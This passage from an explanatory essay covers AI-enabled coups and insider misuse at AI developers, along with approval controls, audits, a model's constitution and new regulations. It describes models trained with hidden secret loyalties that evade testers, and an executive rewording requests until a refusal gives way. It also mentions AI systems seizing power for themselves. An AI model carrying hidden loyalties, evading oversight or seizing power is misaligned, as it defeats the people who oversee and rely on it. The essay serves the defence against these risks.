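- Secret loyalties are the hidden kind, and Forethought thinks they would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project.
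- Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable models for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

These factors can reinforce one another. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with agents that follow any legal instruction. The chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. This may be unethical but legal, so the agents comply. The new model passes the loyalty to its successors, one of which later controls military drones. The army tests the drones before buying them, but if the company's AI is far more capable than the testers' AI, the testers may miss the hidden loyalty.

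Following the usual advice to restrict who can use a powerful model can also create the danger of exclusive access. A company might start with 200 people who can use a helpful-only version and, for good security reasons, remove them until only the chief executive and two deputies remain. Fewer people could then misuse the model, but nobody else would see what those three did with it. Forethought recommends that several independent groups, such as auditors and government safety institutes, have access to dangerous capabilities and monitor their use.

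Most of its other proposals for developers resemble the controls on ordinary insiders, except that they must also bind senior executives. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. Developers could require several people's permission for access to a model without safeguards. To test all the defences together, a designated team should try to get unauthorised access to such a model and to plant a secret loyalty. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

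### How likely is it?

Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of scenarios and comparisons with past coups. All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and armies using it widely. Forethought expects competition between countries to push armed forces into adopting AI hastily, though a sceptic can reply that they test new weapons carefully and will be slow to give up human command. Forethought adds that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so plotters would not need a fully automated army. These are good reasons to think such a coup is possible, but they give little basis for estimating how likely it is.

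Rivalry between companies may also offer some protection. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be more dangerous than several, but it expects rising costs and AI-driven research to reduce the number of leading developers. Rivals also can't see what an executive does with an unreleased model, so competition does less to prevent abuse inside a company than to stop one company from dominating the others.

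A more practical objection is that a leader who wants power will remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes that this could happen to many of them, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. It is harder to justify removing safeguards that barely slow the work. And some leaders might take power if it were easy, but would not spend months dismantling controls in front of their colleagues. The last reason seems the strongest. Forethought also hopes that leaders will support limits because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is less convincing for the head of a leading AI company, who may well expect to be in that position.

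Some people who worry about advanced AI would prioritize a different danger, that AI systems seize power for themselves. The two problems share many remedies, including audits for hidden goals, records of what agents do and protection of the training process. But a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. For example, giving more groups access to a model that is good at hacking makes a coup harder but gives criminals more places to steal it from.

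A company has reason to apply its controls to executives even if it thinks a coup is very unlikely. An executive could use an unrestricted model to spy on a journalist or hide a fraud, and in ACFE's survey, frauds by owners and executives cost the most.

### Why approvals weaken at the top

Suppose Morgan, the chief executive of Dana's company, asks for a helpful-only copy of the newest model with logging switched off, saying it is for a "confidential security review". The rules require approval from the head of security, who reports to Morgan.

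In the earlier model of collusion, an approver had no financial reason to join a scheme if *R* + *qL*, the reward for reporting it plus the expected loss from exposure, was greater than the bribe, *B*. When the maker is also the boss, refusing has a price of its own, *F*, and the condition becomes

*R* + *qL* > *B* + *F*

Suppose there is no reward or bribe, and a head of security who goes along has a 30% chance of being exposed and losing $400,000. The expected loss is $120,000. If refusing would cost the head of security $300,000 in salary and shares, the financial incentive is to agree. Morgan may also be able to make exposure less likely. If the internal auditors report to Morgan and the chance falls to 5%, the expected loss drops to $20,000. Many people would refuse anyway, but the control would then depend on their courage.

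Morgan may not need the approval. Most organisations let senior people grant exceptions, so Morgan could grant an exemption from the review without breaking any rule. A log of exceptions helps only if someone who does not answer to Morgan reads it. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons has a similar gap, because the US president alone can order a launch.

If the head of security refuses, Morgan can appoint another. Suppose only one qualified candidate in five would agree to the request. The chance that at least one of five successive appointees agrees is

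1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Five dismissals in a row would attract attention, but Morgan could learn a lot about candidates' attitudes in their interviews. Adding more approvers from inside the company does not solve this, because they all have the same boss.

### An approval from outside the chain of command

The company could give one of the required approvals to a board member or an outside body. Suppose that each of three internal approvers would give in to Morgan 80% of the time, and an outsider 10% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is

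0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% with three insiders

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 6% with two insiders and an outsider

A technical lock should enforce the approval, since Morgan could order staff to ignore a policy. The split key in the SL5 draft would work if the outsider held one part. The board would need this power over only a few actions, such as exporting weights, switching off logs, using the most capable models without safeguards, and changing who the approvers are. Directors meet too rarely to handle urgent requests, so they would need a rota or a technically qualified delegate.

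Boards have weaknesses too. Directors often depend on the chief executive for information, and may owe their seats to the chief executive's support. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. People still disagree about whether the directors were right, but their legal power to dismiss him was not enough to make the dismissal last. A veto over a single export of model weights might be easier to defend, because it does not force employees to choose between the company and its leader.

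Morgan would find it harder to pressure a government agency, but Forethought also lists heads of state as dangerous insiders. A president could fill the agency with allies and use it to gain control of the companies. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's role. An outside approver would be harder to capture if different branches of government or opposing parties chose its members.

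### Auditors and protected reports

External auditors can find out whether the controls bind executives. With the board's permission, they could use a test account with Morgan's privileges to request a forbidden export and see whether the system refuses. They could also extract every exception directly from the software and ask who granted it. But if Morgan hires the auditors and can replace them, they have the same conflict of interest as the head of security, so a board committee should choose them, set their fee and receive the report directly.

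Forethought wants auditors who look for secret loyalties to see the model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests as a fallback that an internal team work with full access and outsiders check what they can. This gives up a lot when the suspect is an executive, because the internal team works for that executive.

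Employees may notice an abuse long before the next audit. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation in case other forms of transparency fail. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers from punishing employees who manage serious safety risks for reporting such a danger to the authorities. That provision may not cover Dana, who works on business software. Legal protection also does not remove people's reluctance to report a colleague, which kept the officers at Malmstrom quiet. Few people will report Morgan unless the report goes to someone Morgan cannot fire.

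If agents do all the work, no employee may see the abuse. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But false alarms could overwhelm the recipients. If a company's models handle 10 million requests a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they get 1,000 false alarms a day. At one in a million, they get ten, which a small team could investigate.

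### A model that refuses its own developer

Anthropic wants Claude to provide some of the resistance that human staff would. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends for Claude and which it also uses in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under that passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

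If Claude does this reliably, it blocks the chain of events in which agents obey an order to plant a secret loyalty. It also makes one weakness of agents useful. Copies of a model tend to make the same decision, so an executive cannot dismiss the copy that refuses and appoint a more obliging one. But the executive can reword the request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

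1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The company has to record refused requests in a log that the executive cannot delete, and someone independent has to read it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

More seriously, whoever controls training can change the refusal. Morgan could order engineers to fine-tune it away, switch to a helpful-only version that never had it, or rewrite the document that describes it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi noted that Anthropic's constitution does not settle who may amend it or who must approve an amendment. He also thought it was much too early to make the document hard to amend, since its authors would need to correct mistakes.

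Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. This is reasonable, because nobody could repair a model that had bad values and resisted retraining. But it means Claude can decline to help Morgan and still have to accept training that removes its objection, unless it can recognise that training as illegitimate.

Outsiders cannot easily hold the company to the document. According to Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, the document is a tool for shaping the model, but it does not bind Anthropic and carries no legal liability. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, similarly places the real power with the company that builds, configures and sells the model.

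A refusal is still worth having, because Morgan couldn't get around it with a single order. Training it away would take a dataset, a training run, an evaluation and a release, and the controls that keep hidden loyalties out of training would give other people several chances to object. Those controls have to protect the refusal too, so evaluators should test for it before every release, including internal ones, and the outside approver should have to agree to any change in the relevant rules. Forethought also suggests that companies could avoid training models without safeguards, which would leave Morgan no ready-made version to switch to.

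### What the rules require

By December 2026, several sets of rules covered insiders or the internal use of models. Delaney and colleagues analysed the laws and the European code, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the White House accord.

| Rules | What they ask of developers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models; tell the EU's AI Office how each model is used to develop, oversee or test others | Applies only to companies that sign it |
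| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use; review safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company; report regularly | No minimum standard for the plan |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee | Voluntary |

The two state laws, which have almost identical wording, suggest a report on internal risks every three months but allow another reasonable schedule. A company must follow the plan it publishes, so a vague plan is easier to comply with than a demanding one. In Europe, developers that have not signed the code must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not specify whether it covers purely internal use. None of the provisions that Delaney and colleagues cite requires a company to restrain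 its own chief executive.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's controls cover what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems. According to Mascellino, it does not mention misuse by executives or other staff. The board committee could still help address such misuse, because it receives reports from the internal team and both sets of auditors and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

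The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one its chief executive had picked.

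Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them even internally, so someone outside the company would check a new model before an executive could use it. The regulator could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would limit how far a chief executive could replace staff with AI agents. Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

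Delaney and colleagues propose more detailed risk reports in the meantime. A developer would state how many people can query its riskiest internal models, fine-tune them or access their weights, and how many can use versions with fewer safeguards. It would also report security violations and the results of tests in which someone plays a malicious insider. If a new model or an incident undermined the developer's earlier argument that its internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new argument, including the strongest counterarguments. The details about insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because they could help a thief.

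Regulators could use these numbers to notice when access narrows to a few executives, as well as when it spreads too widely. The annex should also list who can override each control and how often they did so, since a count of people with access would not show Morgan's power to grant exceptions. But because the company writes the report, an executive who can switch off a log can also leave the incident out of the annex unless someone outside the company checks it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the report's value depends on whether regulators can assess it.

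### Who should decide in an emergency?

The case for a single commander is strongest when minutes matter. Suppose someone is copying a model's weights at 3 a.m. and the company needs three particular people to agree before it disconnects a data centre. If each has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that all three do is

0.7³ ≈ 34%

If any one of the three may act alone, the chance that at least one answers is

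1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

A single decision-maker also knows they will be blamed for doing nothing, whereas committee members may each wait for someone else to act. Some emergencies call for more than shutting a model down. During a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, a government might ask a company to use a restricted model that night to find the flaw the attackers are exploiting.

Time-limited powers are meant to provide this speed without granting permanent control. Morgan could open the restricted model alone for 24 hours, for that purpose only. The system would notify the board and the external auditor at once, keep a full log and withdraw the permission when the time ran out. Only the board could extend the permission, and people Morgan did not choose would review Morgan's decision within a week.

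It is important that Morgan can't renew the power, because an expiry date achieves little if the person who benefits can keep extending it. Under a 1976 US law, for example, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

Later review also cannot recover weights that Morgan copies to a private server during the 24 hours. Emergency powers should therefore never include exporting weights, retraining a model, switching off logs or replacing the reviewers. These limits might delay a company that needs to move its weights quickly out of a threatened data centre. It can prepare by choosing a second secure site in advance and letting one person start a transfer to that site and nowhere else.

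The power to stop a model is safer than the power to direct one, but a leader can still abuse it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the US commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt AI development almost as soon as it became law. A president could press the secretary to halt a company whose leaders had criticised him, so such orders also need an early expiry date and review by someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge.
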